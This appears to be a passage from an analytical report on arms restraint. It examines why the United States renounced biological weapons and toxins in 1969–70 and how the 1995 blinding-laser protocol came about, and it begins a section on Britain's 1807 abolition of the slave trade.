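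Delay undermined the official doctrine of answering a biological attack in kind. A government would first have to realise that an outbreak of disease was an attack, and then work out who was responsible. It would have to deliver a counterattack and wait for the enemy's population to fall ill. By then the war might be over, or the enemy might have protected itself. The threat of such retaliation would not frighten anyone already willing to risk nuclear war, so the weapons added almost nothing as a deterrent.

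The staff also saw little value in weapons meant to make people ill without killing them. They thought such weapons might help only if the United States used them first, against a poor and unprepared enemy that could not retaliate.

The military also had little demand for the weapons. In the Statecraft interview, Meselson explains that the Army's laboratory could invent what it liked, but a weapon would not be adopted unless one of the services wanted to buy it. A modern air force plans an attack by working out how many aircraft it needs for a given effect, and for most diseases nobody knew enough to do that. Meselson even doubts that any biological weapon ever became standard equipment, which is hard to reconcile with the arsenal that Tucker and Mahan list. He was speaking more than fifty years later and makes at least one clear mistake, crediting Ronald Reagan with a missile defence debate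 from the 1960s. But his general point agrees with the minutes of the October meeting, where an official from the White House science office said that the military would probably choose biological weapons only in rare circumstances.

The summary gave four options, from a full arsenal down to defensive research. The National Security Council staff judged that the political consequences of a full arsenal "would be unacceptable" and that no military advantage would make up for them. This is close to the decision rule set out earlier, with a forgone benefit B near zero and a large political gain P, either of which might have been enough on its own. The paper doesn't address what the staff would have recommended if the weapons had been just as useless but nobody had been protesting.

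### The Joint Chiefs' case

The minutes of the 30 October meeting, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), show Kissinger pressing officials, including Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs, on whether nuclear weapons made biological weapons redundant. Ronald Spiers of the State Department said he could imagine using biological weapons first, almost as a strategic weapon, but thought the country would also be using nuclear weapons in those circumstances. Kissinger asked why it would then need the biological ones.

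Vannoy answered that it depended on how much destruction one wanted, citing Western Europe as an example. Disease kills people but leaves cities and factories standing. He also wanted a "flexible response", meaning a range of weapons between conventional war and a nuclear exchange. He suggested using the milder weapons to attack an island, where troops might land among a population too ill to resist. Kissinger asked whether everyone but the Joint Chiefs rejected the island argument. Spiers replied that he thought there was a consensus for keeping only research.

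Vannoy's best argument was that if the superpowers agreed on strict limits to nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological arsenal with nothing to match it. Nuclear weapons could make biological weapons redundant only while they stayed in place. A treaty that cut nuclear forces deeply would raise the value of whatever weapons remained. Spiers estimated at the meeting that a government that had destroyed its biological weapons would need two or three years to start producing them again from scratch.

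The Joint Chiefs also held that purely defensive research is impossible, because a laboratory testing a mask or a vaccine needs something to test it against and so has to do some offensive work. The final policy reflected this objection.

It is harder to judge how much the Joint Chiefs cared about keeping biological weapons. Vannoy conceded that the country had no militarily significant quantity of lethal ones, and Meselson thinks the chiefs resisted giving up anything in case it set a precedent. But Vannoy told the group that the chiefs would fight to keep their chemical weapons capability.

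### The decision

Nixon met the full National Security Council on 18 November. According to the State Department guide, the discussion focused on chemical warfare, with some time spent on the 1925 Geneva Protocol, the treaty against using gas and germs in war. Biological weapons seem to have been the easier question by then, since almost every agency had already agreed to drop them in the papers prepared beforehand.

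Nixon announced the result a week later, on 25 November. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) records his decision that the United States would renounce every method of biological warfare, lethal or not, and confine its programme to defensive research. The defense secretary was to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. The order still permitted research into the offensive aspects of biological agents where this was needed to work out a defence, as the Joint Chiefs had wanted. It also abolished the term CBW, as Laird had wanted.

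Nixon enjoyed the politics of the decision. Wampler reports that the next day Nixon had Kissinger brief the White House staff on it and other arms control successes, to make the point that Johnson could not have achieved them.

### Why nerve gas stayed

The same order kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation, although the argument that nuclear weapons made biological weapons redundant applied to them too. One reason the National Security Council staff listed for giving up nerve gas was that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a chemical attack, and that the nuclear threat might even be more credible if the country had no gas to reply with. At the October meeting, Kissinger said it was inconceivable that the United States would rely on chemical weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. The country still kept about 30,000 tons of chemical agents.

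If nuclear weapons had been enough to make a weapon of mass killing redundant, Nixon should have given up chemical weapons as well as biological ones. But chemical weapons also had a use on the battlefield. Nerve gas acts quickly and in a fairly confined area, and an army that used it could force the enemy to fight in masks and heavy protective clothing, as its own troops had to. No one could describe a comparable use for biological weapons. The nuclear arsenal made them redundant for killing populations, and they had never been much use for fighting armies.

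Nixon may also have wanted to protect the chemical arsenal. Tucker's review in Issues in Science and Technology suggests that he hoped to deflect criticism of the Vietnam War while keeping the option to modernise chemical weapons, which the Pentagon considered more important. Wright likewise sees a possible compromise, in which Nixon gave up the weapons with the least military use and kept herbicides and tear gas for Vietnam. The order expressly exempted both, which supports this view. On this reading, the war created the need for a concession, and the low value of biological weapons explains why Nixon chose to give them up.

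### Weapons that worked

In his speech Nixon said that biological weapons had unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences and might cause global epidemics. Tucker calls these reasons demonstrably false. Extensive American field trials had shown that the weapons behaved fairly predictably, and the largest, in the 1960s, had shown that attacking a whole city's population was feasible. None of the diseases in the arsenal spread from person to person, so they could not have started a worldwide epidemic. In his account, the programme ended just as 25 years of work had succeeded.

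Tucker finds it plausible that the speech was partly a message to other governments. Defence planners feared that hostile poor countries would acquire biological weapons as a cheap way to counter the American nuclear arsenal. By giving up its own biological weapons, the United States could signal to them that such weapons had little military use and weren't worth the effort, even though its own secret trials suggested otherwise.

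The secret papers complicate this account, because the National Security Council staff also called the weapons uncontrollable and unreliable in a document that no foreign government was supposed to read. Some officials apparently believed what Nixon later said in public. At the October meeting, Kissinger asked whether an epidemic in Western Europe would spread to the East. According to the minutes, Vannoy replied that the eastern population could be prepared. Nobody is recorded as saying that the diseases in the arsenal were not contagious. The science office's representative said there was little data on how effective the weapons would be. Either policymakers had not seen the trial results or they did not trust them.

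Vannoy told the meeting that a biological attack would be highly effective against civilians, and nobody disputed it. Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate whether a weapon can kill from whether its owner has a use for it. The trials settled the first question, and the review was mostly about the second. Nixon's message was misleading because it encouraged governments without nuclear weapons to draw a conclusion that was true only for governments that had them.

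### A cheap weapon that others might want

Since 1963, Meselson had made an argument against biological weapons that would hold even if they were useful. On a visit to the Army's laboratory, he asked a colonel why it produced them, and the colonel said they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that a very cheap strategic weapon was the last thing the United States should want, because the country's security rested partly on the fact that hardly anyone else could afford to destroy a city.

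Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rich nuclear state has strategic power of 100 and a poor state has 5. Both then acquire working biological weapons. The rich state rises only to 101, because it could already destroy anything it wanted, while the poor state rises to 40. The rich state's lead has fallen from 95 to 61, so it would be better off if neither had the weapon. A more effective weapon would reduce its lead further.

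Han Swyter, a former Defense Department official, warned at a National Academy of Sciences symposium in October 1969 that the spread of chemical and biological weapons would reduce American power and deprive the country of the advantage its nuclear and conventional forces gave it. Wright thinks this concern may have been decisive, though she also says that Nixon's precise reasons remain obscure. The officials who met with Kissinger that October knew of the problem. When he asked whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, all agreed that they could. Kissinger also remarked that the low priority of the American programme was a form of tacit arms control, since high-level interest in a weapon tends to raise its priority.

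The United States had a self-interested reason for restraint that was separate from obsolescence. Its nuclear arsenal made biological weapons nearly worthless to it, which kept B small, but restraint was attractive because the weapons were valuable to other countries. The decision rule counts this as avoided harm, H. This reason would have been weaker if the weapons had been as useless as the speech implied.

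### The toxin decision

The November announcement left out toxins, poisons that living things produce but chemists can sometimes make in a laboratory. Officials could therefore class them with either the weapons Nixon had kept or those he had renounced. Toxins make a good test of motive because the two main objections to biological weapons were weaker for a poison that is not alive and cannot infect anyone.

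The existing toxin programme was small. According to Wampler, the Joint Chiefs thought only one toxin, an incapacitating one, deserved further research. In December 1969, Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff advised Kissinger that the decision on toxins should depend on how useful they were as chemical weapons and whether stockpiling them contributed to national security. In *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, Kissinger then ordered a study due on 16 January 1970.

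The United States considered whether to keep toxins however they were made, keep only those that chemists could synthesise, or renounce them all. Meselson recalls that the Joint Chiefs wanted the first option and Laird the second. DuBridge (1970), in *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser*, also favoured the second, because it would let the Pentagon develop additional capabilities and still satisfy most critics. Smith (1970), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, recommended renouncing them all. He found the military case "not persuasive" and the political harm far too great, and he worried that American interest in toxins would encourage other countries to look into them. Meselson (1970), in *What Policy for Toxins?*, told Kissinger that the country would lose "nothing of important value" by giving them up.

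By Meselson's account, Kissinger recommended the middle option, which makes sense only if toxins might have been of some use. Nixon instead renounced all toxins in February 1970. In the Statecraft interview, Meselson says Kissinger later told him that one section of his paper, on the authority and credibility of the presidency, had mattered to the president. The section quoted a newspaper editorial whose writer asked how a president could renounce nerve gas and accept botulism. Nixon had renounced only the first use of nerve gas, but the embarrassment would have been the same. Meselson adds that nobody cared about toxins anyway.

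The evidence for this is a memory of a conversation about another man's reasons, and Meselson wrote the paper that supposedly decided the matter. Smith's memorandum is better evidence because it was written at the time. In it, he also wrote that keeping toxins would undermine the credibility of the November announcement. So the first act of restraint made the second easier. Nixon gave up an option that some of his advisers wanted because keeping it would have spoiled a policy he was proud of. But the option was not worth much, so the episode doesn't show whether he would have given up something valuable for consistency.

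### A treaty without inspections

The British draft had made little progress because the Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together. Then, in the spring of 1971, the Soviet Union proposed a draft on biological weapons alone. Wright thinks the American renunciation may have helped by showing Soviet leaders that the United States was now willing to negotiate. Diplomats finished the Biological Weapons Convention that September, states began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban the possession of an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, but it had no provisions for verifying compliance.

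The minutes of October 1969 help explain why the United States could accept this. Spiers had raised verification as a problem with the British draft. William Cargo, also of the State Department, replied that the problem was less acute if the country was going to limit itself to research anyway, and a colleague added that Washington could then argue for the treaty by pointing to what it would gain from it. Once the government had decided to disarm on its own, the treaty would not make it give up any weapon it would otherwise have kept, even if others cheated. If the Soviet Union did cheat, the United States would respond with nuclear or conventional weapons, as it would have before. In the decision rule, the low military value of biological weapons had reduced both B and the expected loss from cheating, C.

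That reasoning meant the United States would not regret its own decision, but it did nothing to make other states comply. In the sense that Downs and colleagues use, the treaty was shallow only for a state that had already done what it required, and deep for a government that still wanted the weapons. Nobody could enforce it against such a government.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union began work on biological weapons in 1928. It signed the convention but continued in secret, on a scale that, as Tucker notes, eventually dwarfed all other national programmes. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military facility at Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged that the programme had continued in breach of the convention.

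The American review badly misjudged how much other countries valued biological weapons. The National Security Council staff wrote in 1969 that they knew of no country that regarded biological warfare as an important part of its national security, though they admitted that intelligence on the subject was very limited.

The Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear warheads. If a large nuclear arsenal makes biological weapons redundant, Soviet leaders should have been glad to stop their programme too. They may have continued because they thought the Americans were cheating. Wampler lists some grounds for suspicion. A retired American general had said in 1964 that spreading disease over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. Nixon's order permitted some offensive research, in a programme that stayed partly secret. In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that the CIA had kept a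 small stock of biological agents and toxins in violation of the ban.

These facts may have helped Soviet officials justify the programme, but they only partly explain it. The programme was more than forty years old when the Senate inquiry began, so the revelations of 1975 did not start it. Fear of American biological weapons was also a weak reason to want Soviet ones if the American review was right, because retaliation in kind would have been as slow and pointless for the Soviet Union as for the United States.

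Soviet planners may instead have seen a use for biological weapons that the Americans had dismissed. The American staff thought it credible, though tenuous, that the Soviet Union would use them alongside or after nuclear weapons in an all-out war. Or the Soviet programme may have continued because it employed many people and had powerful patrons, much as Soviet whaling fleets kept hunting to meet production targets. Tucker attributes the American programme's survival after 1945 partly to bureaucratic momentum.

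The Soviet case weakens the redundancy argument but does not refute it. Two governments in a similar strategic position reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of weapon, so having a nuclear arsenal does not settle whether a biological one is worth having. That also depends on military doctrine, who controls the budget, and whether outsiders can ask questions. Scientists, senators and newspapers in Washington could make the programme hard to defend, whereas no one in Moscow could do the same.

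Regis concludes that Nixon's decision was naive and one of the great failures of recent politics, because other parties to the convention kept their weapons. Tucker thinks this is too harsh, and as far as the United States is concerned he is surely right. The country lost little by stopping, and a larger American arsenal would not obviously have persuaded the Soviet Union to give up its own.

### The failed protocol

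Once the Soviet violation was public, governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections to the convention. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush refused to sign it. According to Wampler, the administration doubted that the protocol could verify compliance and feared for research on biological defence and for companies' confidential information.

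Meselson, who had served in an American delegation to the talks, blames the pharmaceutical industry's trade association. He says it assumed, without asking drug companies, that they would oppose visits to their factories. Roy Vagelos, a former head of the drug company Merck, told him over lunch that the firm would have welcomed inspections because its secrets lay in research, not manufacturing. By then the United States had withdrawn. One executive's opinion does not show what the industry wanted, and it does not address the worry about defence laboratories, which had nothing to do with drug companies.

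Three decades after giving up biological weapons in 1969, the United States still would not accept inspections. A country loses little by giving up a worthless weapon, but it may lose more by letting foreign inspectors into its vaccine plants and defence laboratories, which are very valuable. The weapons' loss of value therefore made the ban easier to agree on but not much easier to verify.

Meselson still thinks an unverified treaty is better than none, for a reason he credits to a Soviet negotiator. When a government committee discusses whether to build forbidden weapons, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if other countries find out, and a leader who needs others to believe him may hesitate. Soviet leaders nevertheless kept building such weapons for twenty years.

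### How well does redundancy fit?

The timing fits poorly with the strict claim that restraint followed obsolescence. Biological weapons were still improving when Nixon gave them up, and the United States already had the nuclear weapons that supposedly replaced them before the Arkansas factory opened. Biological weapons had probably become less valuable to the United States since 1944, when it did not yet have nuclear weapons. But that decline came early, and it was the politics that changed in the two years before the decision.

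The reasons test gives the claim its best support. Officials wrote in secret, with no public to impress, that the weapons had no clear military use. But they also wrote that keeping them would be politically unacceptable, and the review started because Laird and Kissinger were worried about criticism. Nixon very likely would not have given up a weapon the Joint Chiefs urgently needed just to quiet the protests, since he kept nerve gas, herbicides and tear gas through the same protests. He probably would also have left such a low-priority weapon alone if nobody had complained.

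The pattern of holdouts is the opposite of what we would expect if nuclear weapons had made biological weapons redundant. States without nuclear weapons should have valued biological ones most and been the slowest to give them up. Some did behave that way, including Iraq, which signed the convention in 1972 and built biological weapons in the 1980s. But more than a hundred countries signed, most of them without nuclear weapons, and the largest known violator was the Soviet Union, a nuclear superpower. Tucker believes that many more states would have pursued biological weapons if the United States had not discredited them by giving up its own. He may be right, although some of those states may never have wanted them, and a government that decides against a secret programme seldom records why.

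## Were blinding lasers banned because armies had little use for them?

Blinding lasers were still mostly prototypes when a conference in Vienna prohibited their use in October 1995, whereas the United States had stockpiles to destroy when it gave up biological weapons. The laser prohibition was an advance ban, which states agree to before a weapon has come into wide use. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), Louise Doswald-Beck counts it as the first since 1868, when governments outlawed small exploding bullets. She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigned for the ban, and she took part in the talks. People who think states gave up nothing by accepting the ban say that armies had little use for such weapons anyway.

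### What the protocol forbids

A fairly weak laser can blind someone because the eye concentrates the light. The cornea and lens let through wavelengths between about 400 and 1,400 nanometres and focus them on a tiny spot on the retina, making the beam roughly 100,000 times as intense. Binoculars make the injury worse because they gather more light. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reports that no medical treatment can repair the damage, and that goggles protect only against wavelengths their makers anticipated.

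States added the ban to a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons as its fourth protocol. It forbids them to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions. The protocol defines permanent blindness as an incurable and seriously disabling loss of sight, with vision worse than 20/200. A person with such vision cannot make out at 20 feet what normal eyes make out at 200.

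The protocol lets armies keep range-finders, which time a laser pulse on its way to a target and back, and target designators, which mark a target for a guided bomb. Either can blind someone in the beam's path. The protocol exempts blinding that is incidental to a legitimate use, though states must take all feasible precautions against it. States may also develop, build and store blinding lasers. Ten governments wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them.

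Lasers aimed at optical equipment are the hardest case. A laser can disable a camera that feeds a screen without hurting the person watching, but a beam aimed at binoculars passes through the glass and burns the eye behind it. The protocol exempts incidental blinding by lasers used against optics, but Doswald-Beck argues that the exemption cannot cover binoculars because nobody could call that blinding incidental. However, the ban protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. The American delegation said it wanted this phrase to keep lasers that counter optical systems outside the ban.

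### Nine years of negotiation

At an international Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a draft resolution that treated the use of lasers against people as illegal. A few states that were interested in the weapons opposed it, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. Sweden tried again at the United Nations that year and the next and met the same indifference.

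The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Opponents of a ban argued that a soldier is better off blind than dead, so doctors and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war wounds. In *Blinding Laser Weapons*, Peters (1996) reports an estimate that half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, whereas blinded soldiers never do. (Ann Peters attended the Vienna conference for Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the ban.) The experts disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding, but most wanted a new rule.

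The chance to ban blinding lasers came from efforts to restrict landmines. In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the 1980 treaty, mainly to tighten the rules on mines, and Sweden pressed until the plans left room for a new protocol. Twenty-five countries supported a protocol on lasers by the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995. France and Britain disliked parts of the draft, but only the United States opposed having a protocol at all. Since the conference would probably require consensus, one determined opponent could block the protocol. In February President Bill Clinton told three members of Congress that talks on lasers might draw attention away from landmines. Peters finds this unconvincing because the three were leading campaigners against mines.

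In May Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, most of them unknown to the public and to most of Congress. On 31 July, 51 senators and representatives wrote to William Perry, the secretary of defense, asking the United States to support a ban. The Pentagon reviewed its policy, and on 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, Perry prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and endorsed negotiations.

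The protocol's first article used much of Perry's wording. Many other governments, including France and Germany, would have accepted a broader rule against blinding as a method of warfare. The United States and Britain feared that such a rule could expose soldiers to war crimes charges if they accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder. British delegates said it would force their troops to restrict the normal use of lasers, which would make other weapons less accurate. The German delegation replied that the real concern should be the victims of blinding, not potential war criminals. A few states worked out a compromise on the evening of 3 October, and the conference adopted the protocol on 13 October.

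### Lasers about to go into production

Several of these weapons were close to production in 1995. That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser, the ZM-87, at an arms fair in the Philippines. According to its specifications, it could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres, or an eye behind a magnifying sight at up to five, and could dazzle people at ten. It weighed nearly 73 pounds with its tripod.

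The most advanced portable American model was the Laser Countermeasure System, which mounted on an M-16 rifle. According to Human Rights Watch (1995), it could burn out a person's retinas from up to 3,000 feet away, and the Army wanted about 2,500 of them. On 31 August, the day before Perry's announcement, the military awarded a $16.8 million contract for the first 50, plus 25 low-power training sets.

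The Army maintained that the system's purpose was to disable optics. The Roanoke Times' *Laser Gun Blinds, Is Forbidden* (21 September 1995) quotes an Army spokesman as saying that Perry's policy did not affect the Army's production plans, though he agreed that the laser could blind someone looking through the targeted device. Two weeks later, Deputy Defense Secretary John White ordered the Army to end the programme, on which it had already spent $23 million. The Army gave up the programme reluctantly, according to the Roanoke Times' *Army Halts Work on Lasers That Blind* (1995).

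By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on researching and testing laser weapons without fully fielding one. It sent two Stingray systems, lasers mounted on armoured vehicles, to the Gulf War but never used them. Britain had put a dazzling laser on warships in the early 1980s. American officials also said that Russia, France and Israel had or might have laser weapon programmes. These governments evidently saw some promise in the weapons, though perhaps less than they once had.

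### How useful were they?

In the early 1980s American Army studies called laser weapons "highly effective force multipliers". Planners expected to fight an enemy with many tanks and helicopters, and a laser could disable the sights on both. By 1995 the United States had guided weapons that could destroy such targets from much further away. A laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weaken it, and its operator cannot easily tell whether it has hit anything. Supporters of laser weapons had turned to special operations, such as peacekeeping and counterterrorism. The enemy in those operations would have few electronic sensors, so the likely target was the human eye.

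This assessment comes mostly from Human Rights Watch, which based it on interviews with people in the American programmes. The group was campaigning for a ban, so it had reason to play down what armies would lose, but officials said similar things. Perry reportedly found little support among senior officers for blinding as a method of warfare. Jan Lodal, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said it made many people uneasy and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Peters thinks this statement best sums up the Pentagon's position. The Army was about to buy some of its laser rifles, but admitted that it had not yet worked out tactics for them.

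The Marine Corps was more interested. It ranked a laser for use against optics fourteenth among the 29 types of equipment it most needed for close combat, and hoped to have it fully in service in 2002. It wanted the laser partly because it expected enemies to have lasers of their own. Its planners warned that an enemy laser that could change frequency would stop marines from using binoculars and even from looking towards their opponents.

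Fear of blinding lasers also gave the United States a reason to want a ban. Its forces depended heavily on sights, binoculars and pilots' eyes, so they stood to lose a great deal if such weapons spread. This resembles Meselson's argument against germ weapons, that a strong state gains when everyone gives up a cheap weapon. In 1987 the Pentagon condemned possible Soviet development of blinding lasers while developing laser weapons itself. At an ICRC meeting in 1991, experts thought rich countries could keep blinding lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. The ICRC later said that one would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, but the American laser rifle cost at least $85,000, so the ICRC's claim was at best a forecast.

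### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon gave two explanations on the same day for cancelling the laser rifle. The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reports that its spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, said civilian leaders had found the weapon of little real value. The rifle was also so heavy that the soldier carrying it could have carried nothing else. The newspaper still described the decision as giving in to protests from human rights groups.

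Doswald-Beck quotes a different explanation, given at that day's briefing. The Pentagon saw "an opportunity to stop a proliferation of a new and dangerous weapon", and Perry wanted the United States to lead by giving up lasers intended to blind. The two explanations are compatible if the laser was of little use to American soldiers but dangerous in enemy hands (low B and high H in the decision rule).

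Bacon's remark about the weight is weaker evidence than it seems. Field tests in 1994 had produced complaints about the rifle's 42-pound weight, and more than a year later the military still ordered 50 of them, so the weight cannot have been new information on 5 October. By then the Vienna conference had been under way for more than a week, and American delegates were negotiating a ban on weapons very like this rifle.

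The draft protocol did not clearly cover the laser rifle, which the Army called an anti-optics weapon. By canceling the rifle, the United States therefore gave up more than the protocol clearly required. This suggests that officials cared how the weapon would look in Vienna, though they may have found it easier to cancel because they thought so little of it.

### Usefulness or revulsion?

In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) attributes the ban's success mainly to how little states gave up. Crootof argues that governments knew exactly which capabilities they were forgoing because the lasers' effects were predictable and limited. Dazzlers, which blind people temporarily, often serve the same military purpose, and soldiers may still use other lasers even if they sometimes blind people permanently. Permanent injury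 looks gratuitous when a dazzler would be enough, and Crootof thinks this helped turn the public against the weapon. In the report's terms, S was close to V, so the forgone benefit was small.

Her point about ordinary lasers fits 1995 well, since governments made sure they could keep range-finders and designators. Dazzlers are a weaker case, because her example is their use by American forces in Iraq, years after the ban. A few existed in 1995, and the Marines had taken one, the Saber 203, to Somalia early that year, but senior officials stopped them from using it. Many experts doubted that anyone could build a laser that dazzled without sometimes blinding. Governments may have expected dazzlers to improve, but they did not yet have a proven substitute for blinding lasers.

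Human Rights Watch and the ICRC put more weight on moral revulsion. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* quotes a Swiss delegate in Vienna who said that the humanitarian motive "could and should prevail over all military and strategic considerations". An ICRC official called the protocol a victory of civilisation over barbarity. Both organisations had helped bring about the ban, and in 2015 Human Rights Watch was using it to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons, so it had an interest in showing that moral objections could outweigh military interests. Crootof was arguing against that ban. Statements at a diplomatic conference are also poor evidence of motives, for the same reason that Nixon's speech is.

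The timing of the American reversal supports the campaigners. Between January and September 1995, Human Rights Watch exposed the blinding laser programmes, newspapers took up the subject and members of Congress wrote to Perry. The lasers had not become less useful in that time, no new substitute had appeared, and production was about to begin.

But publicity may have worked partly by making senior officials look closely at the weapons. Human Rights Watch thought that even the secretary of defense's office had no overview of the programmes, and the Pentagon had mentioned only two systems in a March letter to Congress. When Perry reviewed the weapons, few officers defended blinding. If they had told him they needed these weapons as much as range-finders, he would probably have protected both. In his announcement, he called laser systems in general "absolutely vital" to the American military,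 and his delegates in Vienna fought hard over any phrase that might restrict the normal use of lasers.

The low military value of blinding lasers cannot explain the ban on its own, because it also made most governments indifferent. A state that had no plans to build the weapons had little reason to spend time negotiating about them. Doswald-Beck recalls that both this indifference and the opposition of the few states that wanted the weapons were obstacles. The Chinese and American lasers helped overcome the indifference by showing that the threat was real.

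The campaigners also had almost no victims to point to, which is a common difficulty with advance bans. The ICRC addressed this in a 1994 brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The comparison gave people something to be horrified by, and it probably worked better because no government could name a battle that such lasers had won.

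### The record since 1995

An argument about the protocol's meaning began almost at once. On 1 November 1995 an American Army lawyer wrote that the conference had not made it illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier with a laser. Two members of Congress complained that this reading would make the protocol meaningless. In May 1996 Perry replied that the protocol did protect individuals. He added that it allowed research and production, but that he did not intend to pay for weapons American forces could not use.

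The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. The day before, Human Rights Watch warned of an "explosion" of American dazzler programmes and said that some seemed to be modified versions of the earlier blinding lasers. It also released a 1996 report in which American intelligence called Russia the world leader in developing blinding lasers. If the ban encouraged armies to turn to dazzlers, the substitute in Crootof's explanation came partly after the ban, and perhaps because of it. York's critics and supporters had a similar argument about whaling and the replacements for sperm oil.

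British troops later used dazzlers in Afghanistan, and American troops used them there and in Iraq, often to warn people away from checkpoints. Drollette (2014), a former editor at a laser magazine, points out that a device bright enough to dazzle at 300 metres can damage eyes permanently at 50. If the beam widens in proportion to the distance d, its intensity I follows

I ∝ 1/d²

so the light is 36 times as intense at 50 metres as at 300. Some manufacturers try to deal with this automatically. One dazzler has a radar that switches off the beam if it detects anyone closer than 41 metres. The difference between a dazzler and a blinding weapon therefore depends partly on a safety device and on how the soldier uses it.

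Governments have also accused each other of aiming lasers at aircraft and ships. Peters describes four incidents between Soviet ships and American aircraft in autumn 1989, one of which damaged a crew member's sight. In 2018 the United States said that lasers from near a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a laser. Even if these accusations are true, the incidents didn't necessarily break the protocol, which covers only weapons designed to blind permanently and applies to armed conflict.

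Crootof wrote in 2015 that no state had ever used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict and that no party had violated the ban. The first claim may be too strong for the years before 1995. American military intelligence thought it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war, based partly on reports that one side had bought lasers to turn into weapons. There seem to be no confirmed cases of deliberate mass blinding since the ban. Secret programmes are harder to rule out, because states can legally build the weapons and nobody inspects them.

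Newer military lasers mostly have other purposes. Several countries are developing or deploying high-energy lasers that burn through drones and missiles, and the protocol doesn't restrict these unless they are designed to blind people.

### A marginal weapon given up early

Blinding lasers do not pass the strict timing test, because no army had come to depend on them and they had no established value to lose. Their expected value had probably fallen since the early 1980s, as guided weapons improved and the Cold War ended, and this decline is the closest their history comes to obsolescence. But states banned these marginal weapons just as they were about to become widely available.

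The reasons test gives a mixed result. Officials said at the time that the lasers had little value, but most of these statements were public, and the Pentagon's internal review, unlike Kissinger's minutes, is not available. The same officials also spoke of discomfort and proliferation, and they acted under pressure from Congress.

The holdouts test gives the low-value explanation more support. The United States, which had the largest known set of programmes, was the last open opponent. Britain and France, which were also interested in military lasers, worked to narrow the draft. All three accepted the ban once it left their other military lasers alone, and they later joined it, as did Russia and China. However, the protocol did not require any of these countries to close laboratories or admit inspectors.

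The American laser rifle had limited appeal in 1995, partly because it weighed 42 pounds and cost as much as a small house. By 2014 companies were selling dazzlers that weighed less than a pound, one of them for $15,999. A blinding laser would probably be lighter and cheaper now too, so some of the practical reasons to give it up have weakened. If armies still don't want one, that may be because dazzlers are good enough, or because blinding people has become harder to defend.

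## Has a technology been restricted while it was still valuable?

Most of the governments that gave up whaling, germ weapons and blinding lasers lost little by it. The claim that restraint comes only after a loss of value would be weaker if governments had restricted something that was still valuable. Three good candidates are Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and an 1868 agreement on exploding bullets. The slave trade was a business, not a technology, but historians have argued for eighty years about whether it was already in decline when Parliament ended it, and they have better figures for it than exist for most weapons.

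### The British slave trade

In 1807 Parliament banned British subjects from trading in slaves and stopped all slave imports into Britain's West Indian colonies. The ban did not free people who were already enslaved, and Parliament did not pass an act to do so until 1833.

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the plantations were no longer useful to Britain. Planters had grown rich under laws that guaranteed them high sugar prices in the British market. After 1763, new sugar islands with fresh soil joined the empire and competed with the old ones. The American Revolution then cut the islands off from their usual food supplies, and 15,000 slaves in Jamaica died of famine between 1780 and 1787. From then on, in Williams's account, the colonies produced more sugar than they could sell, and British manufacturers, who wanted free trade, saw no reason to keep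 supporting them. "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition," he wrote, in a passage that the historian David Brion Davis quotes in The New York Review of Books.

Seymour Drescher attacked this account in his 1977 book *Econocide*, arguing that abolition was closer to economic suicide. Kaufmann and Pape take many of their figures in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* from Drescher. British ships carried 52 percent of the captives who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 percent in 1803–07, and their sugar was worth about 4 percent of British national income.

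The decline came after Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807. Over the next 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of the world's sugar was down to 15 percent by 1850. The freeing of the slaves in the 1830s contributed to these losses, so the 1807 act was not their only cause.

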